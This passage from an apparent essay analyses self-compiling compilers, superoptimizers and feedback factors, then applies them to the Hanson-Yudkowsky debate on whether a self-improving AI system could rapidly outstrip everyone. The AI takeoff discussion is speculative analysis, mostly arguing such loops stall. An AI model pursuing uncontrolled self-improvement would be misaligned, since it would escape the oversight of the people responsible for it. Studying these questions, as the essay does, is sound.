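GCC's developers evidently don't follow the rule. Ertl found that a recent GCC took several hours to build through its three stages, including compilers for several languages. When he rebuilt version 2.7, from the 1990s, in 2015, it took a few minutes. GCC 8 was about 7 percent slower than GCC 7 because of changes in its source. The trade-off is probably worthwhile for most GCC users, since they run their programs far more often than they compile them.

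### How much a faster compiler helps its authors

A faster compiler may still help its developers reach the next improvement sooner. They repeatedly edit S, compile it and run tests, and they wait less when compilation is faster. Mössenböck thought that avoiding long pauses could raise programmers' productivity significantly, and that even 5 to 10 seconds per module could feel too long.

The effect depends on how much of the work is waiting. Let q be the fraction of a project that the developers spend waiting for the compiler. If the compiler becomes r times as fast, the project takes

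```
1 - q × (1 - 1/r)
```

of its former time. With q at 5 percent and a speedup of 1.3, the saving is a little over 1 percent, or about a day and a half in six months of work. A compiler that took no time at all would save 5 percent. Even if the developers spent half their time waiting, the speedup of 1.3 would save less than 12 percent.

Most of the remaining time goes into working out what to do. Dybvig found the local-call optimizations in version 5 extremely challenging, yet his students later wrote them in a couple of weekly assignments. He explains that he had no assignment sheet with instructions, that his compiler's internal language was more complex than theirs, and that he squeezed the optimizations into existing passes when he should probably have added new ones. The inliner in version 6 started from someone else's paper and depended on Waddell's help. Even with a faster compiler,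 Dybvig would still have needed that paper and that help, and he would still have had to work out how to arrange the local-call optimizations.

The next improvement also tends to be harder to find. Dybvig says that his team usually took "the low-hanging fruit", the easy change with the biggest savings, and then moved on to another part of the system. This is sensible, but it leaves the difficult changes for later. The gains can grow only if the slightly shorter wait for the compiler makes up for that added difficulty.

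TypeScript's compiler used to compile itself, but version 7.0 does not. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) reports that the new compiler cut full type-checking on Slack's shared build servers from about 7.5 minutes to 1.25. Slack's engineers used to leave this check to the servers because their editors took so long to load the code, but the speedup made it practical to run the check on their own machines.

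### TypeScript leaves self-hosting

TypeScript is JavaScript with added type declarations, which specify what kind of value each variable can hold. The compiler checks a program against these declarations and emits ordinary JavaScript. Until 2026 the compiler was itself written in TypeScript. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0 Beta* (2026) describes it as "a bootstrapped codebase that compiles to JavaScript".

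Self-compilation could do little to speed up the TypeScript compiler. Translating TypeScript mostly means removing the types, so compiling the compiler produced much the same program in JavaScript. A JavaScript engine then had to turn that program into machine code every time the compiler ran.

In August 2024 Anders Hejlsberg, who leads TypeScript's design, began prototyping a new TypeScript compiler in Go, a language that is compiled to machine code before it runs. Microsoft's *A 10x Faster TypeScript* announced the result in March 2025, when the new compiler was still incomplete. It processed the 1.5 million lines of the VS Code editor in 7.5 seconds, compared with 77.8 seconds for the old compiler. On five other projects it was between 9 and 13.5 times as fast.

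Roughly half of the Go port's tenfold speedup came from machine code and half from using several processor cores at once, according to 2ality's *A closer look at the details behind the Go port* (2025). Since the two gains multiply, equal shares would be about 3.2 times each. The post's other figures roughly agree. Type checking takes about two thirds of the time, and four checkers running in parallel do it 2 to 3 times as fast. The remaining third speeds up in proportion to the number of cores, so on four cores the whole job runs 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast.

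Go's compiler had moved in the opposite direction, from C into Go, and lost half its speed. In both cases the developers kept the program's structure and changed its language. Hejlsberg's team ported the compiler instead of rewriting it because the new one had to behave like the old one. A tool translated much of the code, with some human help.

People had to redesign the data structures. The old compiler ordered types by numbering them as it created them, which doesn't work when several checkers create types at once in an unpredictable order. The team also had to accept some duplicated work, since each checker builds its own picture of the program. An optimizer restricted to changes it can prove safe would have had great difficulty finding such a design.

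Microsoft released the Go version as TypeScript 7.0 in July 2026. Full builds are typically 8 to 12 times as fast as with version 6. On Microsoft's test machine, building VS Code takes 10.6 seconds instead of 125.7, or 7.5 seconds with eight type checkers instead of four. The gain depends on the project and the computer. In *TypeScript 7 vs 6*, Aleinikov (2026) measured type-checks only 2.9 to 5.1 times as fast on a real project.

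TypeScript 7.0 had no interface for other programs to call, so some tools still need version 6 alongside it. Version 7.1 introduced a preview of a new interface in October. *Announcing TypeScript 7.1 Beta* (Rosenwasser, 2026) describes 7.1 as faster than 7.0 and says it uses less memory. By 4 December, the team had further improved 7.1's speed and memory use, according to *Announcing TypeScript 7.1 RC* (Rosenwasser, 2026).

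The port was a one-time gain too, because the team can't move from JavaScript to machine code twice. It also means that making the TypeScript compiler faster no longer speeds up the compiler's own build, because Go's compiler now builds it.

### Compilers that changed their own source

In all these cases, a person decided what to change. Williams (2013) replaced the person with random variation and selection in *Evolution of Tail-Call Optimization in a Population of Self-Hosting Compilers*. Each program contained a small compiler and a copy of its own source, and it reproduced by compiling that source. An unmutated program was therefore a fixed point, and a useful mutation led to a new fixed point.

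The optimization in the title concerns function calls. Before calling a function, a program normally records where to resume when the function returns. If the call is the last thing the caller does, this record is useless, and a good compiler leaves out the code that makes it. Williams's original compiler always included that code. Its source handled two kinds of call in separate places, so the complete optimization needed a change in both.

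Williams used two kinds of mutation:

- "Bloat" replaced an expression with a randomly chosen test that led to the same expression whether it came out true or false. The compiler still gave the same results but had more source to compile.
- "Shrink" removed code, often by replacing an expression with one of its parts. This usually broke the compiler.

Very occasionally, a bloat mutation and a shrink mutation combined well. The bloat mutation added a test for whether the next step was a return, and the shrink mutation removed the useless record from the branch taken when it was. The compiler then performed half of the optimization.

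Williams states the same condition as Dybvig's rule, that an optimization must save at least as much work as it adds. But enforcing this condition in every generation would have selected against the first step, because a bloat mutation always makes reproduction take more work. Williams therefore alternated between two selection criteria, switching every ten generations. The first favoured programs with more tests that sometimes came out true and sometimes false. The second favoured programs that executed fewer return instructions while reproducing, a good proxy for the total work.

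Every mutant also had to compile its source to produce a daughter, and the daughter had to produce a granddaughter. Williams kept the mutant if the daughter and granddaughter had the same length. This test is a looser version of GCC's comparison of stages 2 and 3.

Each run started with 200 identical programs. The complete optimization appeared within 100 generations in 81 of 100 runs, with a median of 29 generations. The original program executed 551 returns to reproduce. One half of the optimization reduced that to 333, the other half to 432, and both together to 183, about a third of the original. In 35 percent of the successful runs, the halves arose in separate lines of descent and combined when two programs exchanged code.

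The halves also saved slightly more together than the sum of their separate savings. Alone they saved 218 and 119 returns, a total of 337, but together they saved 368, possibly because each half reduced the work of compiling the other's source code.

After that, this optimization could produce no further gains. The programs had evolved a well-known technique for a very small language, through mutations that Williams had designed with such changes in mind. He hoped that later programs might evolve a better order for the compiler's tests, or the ability to remove code that never runs. The first would need a new kind of mutation and the second many more random tests, and Williams would have had to write both.

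## Optimizers for which running faster also means optimizing better

The main exception to the fixed-point derivation is an optimizer that searches for better code until a time limit stops it. A compiler containing such an optimizer can keep improving for several rounds of self-compilation with no change to S.

A faster compiler optimizes better only if its optimizer's search limit is set in seconds. If the optimizer stops after a fixed number of search steps, a faster compiler takes the same steps and finds the same code, only sooner, so the earlier derivation that compiling itself speeds it up only once still applies.

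### A series that stops at 1.25

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, estimated how much a compiler could gain from this effect. If one round of self-compilation makes the compiler 20 percent faster, it can do 20 percent more searching for optimizations in the same time. Yudkowsky assumed, though he called this unrealistic, that 20 percent more searching yields 20 percent more speedup. The next compiler would then be 24 percent faster than the original.

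Write s(n) for the compiler's speed after n rounds, with s(0) = 1 for a stage 1 compiler fresh from a crude seed. Then

```
s(n+1)  =  1 + k × s(n)         with k = 0.2

s(1)    =  1 + 0.2 × 1      =  1.2
s(2)    =  1 + 0.2 × 1.2    =  1.24
s(3)    =  1 + 0.2 × 1.24   =  1.248
```

The 1 in the formula is the speed of S without optimization. It appears in every round because the compiler starts from the same source each time. The successive gains are 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, each a fifth of the one before. This ratio, k, is the *feedback factor*, the additional improvement in the next round per unit of improvement in this one. The speed settles where s = 1 + k × s, which gives s = 1/(1 - k), or 1.25 for k = 0.2.

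All the later rounds together therefore raise the gain from 20 to 25 percent. Developers could get the same result in one round by letting stage 1 search for 25 percent longer, since 1 + 0.2 × 1.25 is also 1.25.

Larger values of k give very different results:

| k | Speed after one, two and three rounds | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 | Settles at 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
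| 0.9 | 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | Settles at 10 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | Rises by 1 every round |
| 1.1 | 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 | Each gain is 10 percent larger than the last |

At k = 1, the compiler keeps getting faster, but its gains don't grow. When k is above 1, the gains compound. With k = 1.1, the compiler would be more than 1,200 times as fast after 50 rounds.

### When more searching brings less than proportional gains

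Yudkowsky's formula uses one number for two different things, the size of the first gain and the share of each gain that carries over into the next. A real optimizer could bring a large first gain and almost no feedback. To allow for that, let g(s) be the speed of the compiler that a compiler of speed s produces from S before its time runs out:

```
s(n+1)  =  g(s(n))
```

On a graph of g(s) against s, the next compiler is faster than the present one wherever the curve lies above the diagonal g(s) = s. The process stops where the curve meets the diagonal, because a compiler of that speed produces another of the same speed.

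Whether the process converges to such a point depends on the slope of g there, which is the local value of k. If the compiler's speed is 0.01 below the crossing and the slope is 0.2, the next compiler will be about 0.002 below it, and the one after that 0.0004. If the slope is 1.5, the gap will grow to 0.015 and then 0.0225, so the speed moves away from the crossing. The diagonal has a slope of 1, and a curve that starts above it and passes below it must be flatter than the diagonal where they cross, so the process settles there.

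Any program equivalent to S needs some minimum time to run, so the curve has to cross eventually, and a feedback factor of 1 or more could last only for a while.

The curve can also cross the diagonal more than once. Suppose the optimizer could find some large improvement only if the compiler ran at twice its original speed. Starting from a speed of 1, the compiler would settle at 1.25 and never find that improvement. If the same compiler ran on a computer twice as fast, it might find the improvement and settle at a much higher speed.

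In practice, g rises in steps, since an optimizer either completes a search within the limit or doesn't. If a speedup isn't enough to complete any further search, the next compiler is identical to the current one. If we ignore small variations in timing, the compiler would then reach an exact fixed point after a few rounds.

### Why speed adds little to an exhaustive search

The optimizers that come closest to Yudkowsky's example are *superoptimizers*, which search through many candidate programs for a cheaper equivalent. The simplest kind tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. If there are b choices for each instruction, there are b^L sequences of length L. A search that can test N sequences before its time runs out therefore reaches a length of about ln N / ln b, and making it r times as fast adds ln r / ln b. With 100 choices per instruction:

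```
20 percent faster:    ln 1.2 / ln 100   =  0.04 more instructions
twice as fast:        ln 2   / ln 100   =  0.15 more instructions
100 times as fast:    ln 100 / ln 100   =  1 more instruction
```

If a compiler had just enough time to test every five-instruction sequence, a 20 percent speedup would let it also test 0.2 percent of the six-instruction sequences.

Suppose each extra instruction of search length made the compiler 5 percent faster. A speedup of 20 percent would then lead to a further 0.2 percent, so the feedback factor k would be about 0.01. The compiler's speed would go from 1 to 1.2 to 1.202 and then hardly change.

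*Scaling up Superoptimization* (Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of variations of the basic operations at 400 to 1,000 for both ARM and x86 processors. With 400 choices for each instruction, doubling the speed of a search adds less than an eighth of an instruction to the length of the sequences it can cover in the same time.

The word "superoptimizer" comes from Massalin's 1987 paper *Superoptimizer*, which describes an exhaustive search for short programs on the Motorola 68020 processor. One test case was a function that returns 1 for a positive number, -1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Sun's C compiler used nine instructions for it, and clever programmers could write it in six. The search found a four-instruction version with no jumps, which computes the answer by adding and subtracting the carry bit left by earlier operations.

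The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer used logic to prove whether each candidate program was correct. It tested about 40 programs a second and could search programs of up to three instructions in reasonable time. A later version tested 50,000 a second by running each candidate on a few chosen inputs, which immediately eliminated nearly all the wrong ones. It also skipped any sequence containing a part that a shorter one could replace. These changes let it search programs of up to 12 instructions in several hours.

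The later version was 1,250 times as fast. With 100 choices per instruction, that would have added only about one and a half instructions, so most of the increase from three to 12 instructions must have come from reducing the number of choices. Four hours at 50,000 programs a second is about 720 million programs, or roughly 5.5 to the 12th power, so Massalin's search behaved as if each instruction had five or six choices. With that many choices, a 20 percent speedup adds about 0.11 instructions instead of 0.04, so k is larger but still small.

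Massalin concluded that the superoptimizer had "limited usefulness as a code generator for a compiler" and mainly used it to help write assembly language by hand. The program was about 300 lines of assembly language, but Massalin did not report running it on its own code.

### Souper and the compiler it belongs to

Souper is a superoptimizer for LLVM, described in *Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017). It picks an integer that a program computes, gathers the instructions leading up to it, and looks for a more efficient way to compute it. It searches with a solver rather than trying every sequence. A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that there are none.

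1. The solver finds a replacement that gives the right answer on some input.
2. The solver then looks for any input on which the replacement gives a wrong answer.
3. If there is one, Souper rules out that replacement and returns to step 1. If there is none, the replacement is correct.

Souper first looks for replacements that need no new instructions, then for those that need one, and so on. It stops the solver when a time limit expires, so a faster Souper can find more replacements.

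Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper to compile LLVM and Clang, nearly three million lines of C++. For this build, they limited it to replacing computed values with constants, which should almost always help. The build took 88 minutes, compared with 13 without Souper. Souper stores its results, including its failures, and a second build that reused them took 14 minutes.

The resulting Clang was 4.4 percent smaller but about 2 percent slower. Most of the reduction in size seems to have come from proving that internal self-checks could never fail. Sasnauskas and colleagues could not explain the slowdown, though they suspected an unlucky interaction with LLVM's other optimizations. Versions of Souper based on earlier releases of LLVM had made Clang faster. (In a more thorough mode, the optimized compiler failed 92 of about 17,000 tests, apparently because Clang's source broke rules of C++ that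 Souper relied on.)

Compiling Clang with Souper is the closest any of these superoptimizers came to Yudkowsky's loop, and the first round made Clang slower. Even a faster Clang would not have sped up the search much, because the solver, Z3, is a separate program. To complete the loop, somebody would have to compile Souper and Z3 with Souper as well, then run the search again with the faster versions.

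Souper has probably helped compilers more by giving their developers ideas. Regehr's *Souper Results 2* reports that an earlier version made about 16,000 improvements while building LLVM. After his group removed duplicates and irrelevant details, about 1,500 distinct optimizations remained that LLVM could not perform. One applied where LLVM had already determined that the last four bits of a number were zero but had not inferred that the last three were. While compiling a standard set of benchmark programs, a Souper-built LLVM ran the code improved by this optimization about 286 million times. The message *new set of superoptimizer results* told LLVM's developers that adding the most frequently used optimizations would probably make LLVM compile those programs faster.

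LLVM's developers added some of Souper's suggestions by hand, and Microsoft added 40 to Visual C++. Each adopted suggestion changes the compiler's source and so moves the compiler to a new fixed point. Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that it also leaves fewer optimizations for Souper to find.

### How much more a faster Souper finds

An experiment in *Dataflow-based Pruning for Speeding up Superoptimization* (Mukherjee, Kant and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough measurement of the feedback. The researchers changed Souper to reject some incorrect candidates without calling the solver. If the original code always produces an odd number, for example, Souper can discard every candidate that always produces an even one. They ran Souper with and without this change on 269,113 pieces of code, with a limit of 300 seconds for each.

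| | Total time | Pieces improved | Searches stopped at a time or memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new rules | 33.76 hours | 10,095 | 36,757 |
| With the new rules | 14.54 hours | 10,892 | 21,682 |

Souper became 2.32 times as fast and found improvements for 8 percent more pieces of code. A shorter time limit would have increased that difference, to 13 percent at about ten seconds. About 15,000 fewer searches hit a limit, but only about 800 more succeeded, because most of the searches that now finished had no improvement to find.

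On this evidence, a 20 percent speedup would help Souper find perhaps 1 or 2 percent more improvements. Suppose that all of Souper's improvements together made the compiler 20 percent faster, far more than Clang gained, and that each contributed equally. Finding 1 or 2 percent more would then make the compiler 0.2 to 0.4 percent faster, so k would be between 0.01 and 0.02. This estimate may be somewhat low, because the new rules shortened failed searches more than successful ones, and speeding up every search equally might have found more improvements.

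How much the search can speed up a program also matters. Liu, Mada and Regehr (2023) report in *Minotaur* an average speedup of 7.3 percent on one set of benchmarks from a superoptimizer for vector instructions, which operate on several numbers at once. If a compiler gained that much, finding 2 percent more improvements would add only about 0.15 percent to its speed.

### Searches that avoid the exponential cost

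Some methods can find long programs without trying every sequence of instructions. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes the best known, STOKE, which was built for x86 machine code. STOKE repeatedly makes a random change to a program, such as replacing one instruction or swapping two. It then scores the result by how many output bits are wrong on a set of test inputs and by how long the instructions should take. STOKE always keeps a change that improves the score and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, so that it doesn't get stuck too easily. A theorem prover checks the promising candidates.

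STOKE's greatest success was a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The code GCC generated at full optimization performed four multiplications and combined their results. STOKE replaced all of this with a single instruction, and its version ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's and slightly faster than one experts had written by hand.

This kind of search works when a partly correct program scores better than a wrong one, because STOKE can then find the program piece by piece. In the ideal case, it would find each instruction separately, so a ten-instruction program with 100 choices per instruction would take about 1,000 attempts instead of 100^10. A 20 percent faster search could then handle programs 20 percent longer. That would be close to Yudkowsky's assumption that results grow in proportion to the amount of searching, and k could be much larger than in an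 exhaustive search.

Many programs are far from this ideal. One of STOKE's tests was to round a number up to the next power of two. The right answer has a single 1 among its bits, so a program that always returns zero gets all but one bit right on every input. It scores almost perfectly but contains no useful part of the solution. STOKE failed to build a correct rounding program from scratch, and it also failed on two other tasks with similar misleading partial solutions, though it could still improve the existing versions.

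Even when a random search can succeed, the time it takes varies enormously. Koenig, Padon and Aiken (2021) found in *Adaptive Restarts for Stochastic Synthesis* that such searches often stay at one score for a long time before moving to the next, and that a few take far longer than the rest. A slightly faster computer won't make many of those finish in a reasonable time. A better rule for when to give up and start again made the search about ten times as fast, a far larger speedup than most compilers gain by compiling themselves.

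Schkufza and colleagues tested STOKE on small functions, not on a compiler. It could optimize only stretches of code without loops, and it took up to an hour per function on a cluster of 40 computers. At an hour each, a compiler with 10,000 such stretches would occupy the cluster for more than a year.

Dividing a long program into short windows also avoids much of the searching. Phothilimthana and colleagues found that in an hour, a plain exhaustive search could produce programs of only three ARM instructions. Their improved search reached five. It worked forwards from the inputs and backwards from the required outputs until the two met, so each side had to cover only about half the program's length. When they applied it to one window at a time, taking the surrounding code into account, it could produce a program of 16 instructions within ten minutes.

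Searching window by window takes time roughly proportional to the length of the program, so at first a 20 percent faster search gets through 20 percent more windows. During that phase k can be fairly large. Once the search has covered every window, extra speed helps only if the windows get longer, and search time again grows exponentially with length. The result may also fall short of the best program, because some improvements don't fit inside any window. For example, no series of short replacements leads from GCC's multiplication routine to STOKE's.

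A third option is to search in advance. Bansal and Aiken, in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, ran an exhaustive search once and stored the results as a table of replacement rules. A compiler can look up a rule almost instantly, and on some small, calculation-heavy programs the table made already optimized code 1.7 to 10 times as fast. But a compiler with a fixed table finds the same rules however fast it runs, so k falls to zero and the fixed-point derivation applies again. Feedback would return only if the faster compiler also sped up the search that fills the table.

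### Using a superoptimizer to narrow its own search

A superoptimizer can also be used to reduce the number of candidates it has to test. Mukherjee and colleagues ran Souper on lists of its own candidates. Whenever it found a simpler form of one, they looked for an easy way to stop it from generating that candidate again. This helps more than a faster search would, because a rule that removes some of the choices for each instruction shrinks the search by a larger factor when the program is longer. If a set of rules cut the choices per instruction from 100 to 50, a search for five-instruction programs would have 1/32 as many sequences to test.

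People still had to turn Souper's findings into rules and add them to the compiler's source code. Two other projects use machine learning to improve the search. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) trains the part of STOKE that proposes changes, and *PrediPrune* (2025) trains a model to discard some of Souper's candidates before the solver checks them.

Massalin's program needed less help because it could fill its own table of sequences to skip, by searching for sequences that had a shorter equivalent. It had to confirm each equivalence with its slow logical test, which could handle only about three instructions in reasonable time. Finding longer sequences to skip would have meant another exhaustive search, with the same exponential growth in running time.

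## What makes a self-improvement loop stall or compound

Yudkowsky's main argument was about ordinary compilers, whose optimizers have no time limit. He brought up the series that stops at 1.25 only to deal with an exception. He made the argument in late 2008, during an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished the exchange in 2013 as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They disagreed about whether an AI system that could improve its own design might become far more capable than everyone else within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky thought this likely, and he used compilers as a familiar example of a tool that works on itself without making such rapid gains.

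His argument has five steps:

1. An optimizer preserves what a program computes and changes only its cost in time or memory.
2. What a compiler computes is a translation, and its optimizations are part of that translation.
3. After compiling itself, a compiler therefore performs the same optimizations as before, only sooner.
4. Improvements can feed on one another only if each makes the system better at finding the next.
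5. Self-compilation therefore speeds up a compiler once and then stops.

The third step is the fixed-point derivation in words. The fourth step applies to any process that works on itself, which is why compilers are relevant to other self-improvement loops.

Yudkowsky also argued that a compiler can't judge whether a different output would be better, because it has no information about what a program is for. But people impose this restriction on compilers, and another kind of program could be free to rewrite its own methods. We can't tell from the compiler argument whether such a program would keep improving.

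### One bond

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compared the self-optimizing compiler to someone who buys a single bond. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a ten-year bond for $10,000. It pays him $500 a year, which he spends, and when it matures he buys another. He points out that he has used his earnings to increase his earnings. That is true, but he has done it only once. If y is the total he has earned after t years, then

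```
without the bond:          y  =  100,000 × t
with the bond:             y  =  100,500 × t
reinvesting the income:    dy/dt  =  A·y,  so y grows as e^(A·t)
```

In the first two lines, y rises at a constant rate. In the third, dy/dt is proportional to y, so y grows exponentially.

In Yudkowsky's example of real reinvestment, a man starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and puts 80 percent of the interest into more bonds, so his holdings grow by 4 percent a year. After 50 years they would be worth about $711,000 and pay about $35,500 a year. If he had spent all the interest, they would still be worth $100,000 and pay $5,000 a year.

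Compiling a compiler with itself speeds it up only once. Its users keep the benefit, but the next self-compilation starts from the same source code, so the extra speed only makes that compilation finish sooner.

The man also suggests buying a $100 bond every year. At 5 percent, his annual income would rise by $5 each year, and a graph of his total earnings would curve upwards. Yudkowsky still didn't count this as strong feedback, because the man would buy the same $100 bond whether or not he had become richer. A series of improvements can look like compounding in the same way. Chez Scheme's compiler became faster over several versions, but mainly because Dybvig's team kept working on it.

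The comparison with bonds is limited because a compiler doesn't build on its previous machine code. An investor keeps his old bonds and adds to them, so if he always reinvests the same share of his interest, each year's gain is a little larger than the last. With growth of 4 percent a year, the feedback factor, k, is 1.04. By contrast, even a compiler that searches until it reaches a time limit starts over from S in each round, so its k can easily be far below 1.

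### Adding to the total from outside

Yudkowsky's test for feedback is to increase the accumulated quantity from outside and see whether the rate of growth rises. Suppose $10,000 falls out of the sky. At 5 percent interest, the effect on the man's future income depends on his habits:

| Habit | Amount of the $10,000 invested | Increase in yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| Owns one bond and spends the rest | $0 | $0 |
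| Buys a $100 bond every year | $0 | $0 |
| Invests 0.1 percent of all his money | $10 | $0.50 |
| Invests half of any money he finds | $5,000 | $250 |

In a self-hosting compiler, what accumulates is speed, and the easiest way to add some from outside is to use a faster computer. In the earlier example, stage 2 took 84.6 seconds to compile S. On a machine twice as fast, it would take 42.3 seconds but produce the same output, byte for byte, so the next round would also take 42.3 seconds. If the developers then moved back to the old computer, compiling S would again take 84.6 seconds.

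If the optimizer has a time limit, a faster computer can change the output, but the experiment with Souper suggests the effect is small.

The test gives a similar result when applied to a compiler together with its developers. A faster compiler shortens their wait for each build, which helps them improve the next version, but only a little, because they spend most of their time working out what to change.

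### EURISKO

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could change its own methods. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to design things like electronic circuits and fleets for the space war game Traveller. Some of these heuristics suggested new ones and could be applied to any heuristic in the system, including themselves. For example, EURISKO started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and derived "investigate cases close to extremes" from it.

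Lenat found that most of the conceptual work was choosing a representation for the heuristics. Almost any change to a heuristic would break it if the representation was unsuitable. His representation worked well enough for EURISKO to become Traveller champion without having played a human opponent before.

Even so, EURISKO stalled. Its improved heuristics led to some further improvements, but fewer and fewer of them. Lenat helped by removing bad heuristics, but eventually he could get no further either. EURISKO's gains made it better at improving itself, which a compiler's gains do not do, so a loop can have this property and still stall.

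Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stalled because it changed itself blindly or by simple rules, which is a slow way to find good changes among a vast number of possibilities. He thought it lacked "insight", meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. This is plausible but hard to test, because he gave no way to measure insight apart from its results. Lenat had his own theory, which led him to start Cyc, a project to give a computer human knowledge piece by piece.

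The superoptimizers suggest a more specific explanation. If each improvement requires a longer sequence of changes than the last, a nearly blind search takes many times as long to find it, and slightly better heuristics could not offset that. But nobody seems to have measured k for EURISKO, and Lenat's help makes it hard to tell how much the program achieved alone.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson objected that "recursion" could mean two things. It could mean accelerating growth, in which case Yudkowsky still had to show that a particular system would have it. Or it could mean a loop of factors that each encourage the next, but such loops need not accelerate.

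The series that converges to 1.25 is one such loop. Hanson also thought that Yudkowsky's equations left out things that even simple models of economic growth include.

Yudkowsky agreed that a self-improvement loop need not accelerate. He said most AI systems would not take off, and that a system whose output is flat or bounded can remain stuck indefinitely, as self-optimizing compilers do. He used "recursion" to mean a change from progress that depends on time, y = F(t), to progress whose rate depends on what has already been achieved, dy/dt = F(y). Whether the loop stalls or compounds then depends on F.

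Yudkowsky also described recursion as the difference between a system in which outside help changes the rate of progress tremendously and one in which it has only a small effect. Hanson replied that he didn't know where to draw the line. It can be drawn where the feedback factor, k, equals 1, because the effects of a push last only if k is at least 1.

Hanson later added an argument from history in *Foom Debate, Again*. He grants that an AI system's ability to change its own design would be a new factor in growth and might matter. But he counts many dozens of factors that have come and gone over the last few million years, and only three occasions when growth suddenly became much faster and stayed that way. One more factor is therefore unlikely to cause a fourth unless it is special in some way.

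Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in 2008 by saying that a mind redesigning the machinery it thinks with would be special, because history contains no example of one. People had improved their knowledge and tools, but the basic workings of their brains had stayed the same. Hanson's count is still a reason for caution, since people could have said of many past inventions that they were unlike anything before. How strong a reason it is depends on how one counts factors and on whether the earlier factors resemble this one in the way that matters. The growth record alone can't settle either question.

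### Tyler's objection

Tim Tyler, a programmer who took part in the discussion, argued in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that the loop was already running. He describes people and machines as one system that improves itself. High-level languages do work that programmers once did by hand, and refactoring tools reorganize a program's source without changing what it does. Programmers use these tools to write better tools. Tyler also gives the example of modern processors, which nobody could design without computers.

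He also rejected the idea that a program either has insight or lacks it. He had worked on refactoring tools, and in his experience they improved through thousands or even millions of tiny steps. He expected machines to take over programming gradually in the same way, with people reviewing their code less and less often.

One reply was that people were writing the code for all those steps, and that the process would be different if the tools wrote it themselves, faster than people did. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and hoped that a team could use its tools to build better tools. A mouse helps with some of the work of designing computers, but people still have to do the rest, so k stays below 1. Yudkowsky guessed that computers made such work perhaps 10 percent more productive. Hanson thought that figure was far too low for office work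 in general, but Yudkowsky was counting only the improvement that goes into making better tools.

Tyler was right that the loop exists. Compilers have helped people write better compilers since the 1950s. The disagreement that remains is about how strong the loop is and what would happen as people left it. Suppose machines do a share q of the work and people do the rest. If the machines became infinitely fast and the amount of human work stayed the same, the whole job would be 1/(1 - q) times as fast:

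| Share done by machines (q) | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from human work |

Handing over tasks gradually can therefore suddenly increase speed near the end. Tyler's reviews would also matter more than he suggests, because even a brief human check can take up most of a cycle once everything else is fast.

### Hall's threshold

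*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) discusses what some researchers call the "bootstrap fallacy", the belief that a program could learn and improve itself without limit. Decades of failed attempts support their view. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Hall finds it ironic that the attempts people cite most often, EURISKO and Lenat's earlier program AM, came closest to succeeding.

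Hall asks whether there is a threshold, which he calls universality, above which a system can improve itself without limit. He treats speed as a separate question. A program with human-level abilities might run a thousand times as fast as a person and read a book in a second, but it would not necessarily be able to learn anything a person couldn't. He argues that a chimpanzee would never build an AI system as clever as a chimpanzee, no matter how long it worked. A system that gains only speed stays on the same side of Hall's threshold, much as a compiler can run faster without producing better code.

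Hall's best evidence that something has crossed the threshold is the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memories, die, and can become too attached to their ideas, but the community replaces its members and sometimes its basic theories, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible but would probably take a community of AI systems, each as capable as a research scientist. This would make a takeoff slower than some people expect.

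The example of science gives his view some support but doesn't prove it. Science has grown partly because the number of scientists has grown, so its record doesn't show how fast a community of fixed size would improve. There may also be a limit that science hasn't visibly reached yet.

### Yampolskiy's three levels

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels:

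- Self-modification changes a program's code without improving it. Some computer viruses do this to avoid detection.
- Self-improvement makes a program better at its task, but the gains soon diminish and the basic method stays the same.
- Recursive self-improvement also makes a program better at improving itself, and can replace its basic method repeatedly.

In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the third level. He puts optimizers at the second, and his example is a supercompiler, a program that optimizes source code, applied to its own source. He suggests it might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. These figures are illustrative, and they don't fit an ordinary compiler, which gains nothing in the second round. An optimizer that worked on its own optimized source could find a little more each time, until none of its rules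 applied.

Yampolskiy doesn't count buying more memory or a faster processor as recursive self-improvement, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself, but he would count designing a new kind of memory. He calls a loop *direct* if the system makes all the changes itself and *indirect* if, for example, people and AI systems work together. Unlike Tyler, he hesitates to call today's partnership between people and AI self-improvement, because the people haven't been enhanced.

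He also collects arguments that such loops must fail. One is that a program cannot rewrite itself to solve a problem it couldn't solve before, because the rewriting would count as part of how it solved the problem. This shows only that the program could have reached the solution eventually, and a loop can still be useful if it cuts the time from a million years to a day.

Mahoney also argues that if a program produces its successor without any outside input, and each successor does the same, then the first program and the number of rounds are enough to specify the latest version. The number one million takes only about 20 bits to write down, so a million rounds add almost no information. This limits ability less strictly than it might seem, because working out the consequences of a short set of rules can take enormous effort. But the argument helps explain why outside measurements are valuable,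 such as the profiles that made compilers faster after self-compilation had stopped helping.

A more practical obstacle is deciding whether a change is an improvement. A new version of a program that plays chess better but poker worse is hard to rank against the original. Compilers largely avoid this problem because each version must preserve what programs compute, so developers can compare running times. EURISKO had no such simple check, and Lenat had to remove some of its heuristics himself.

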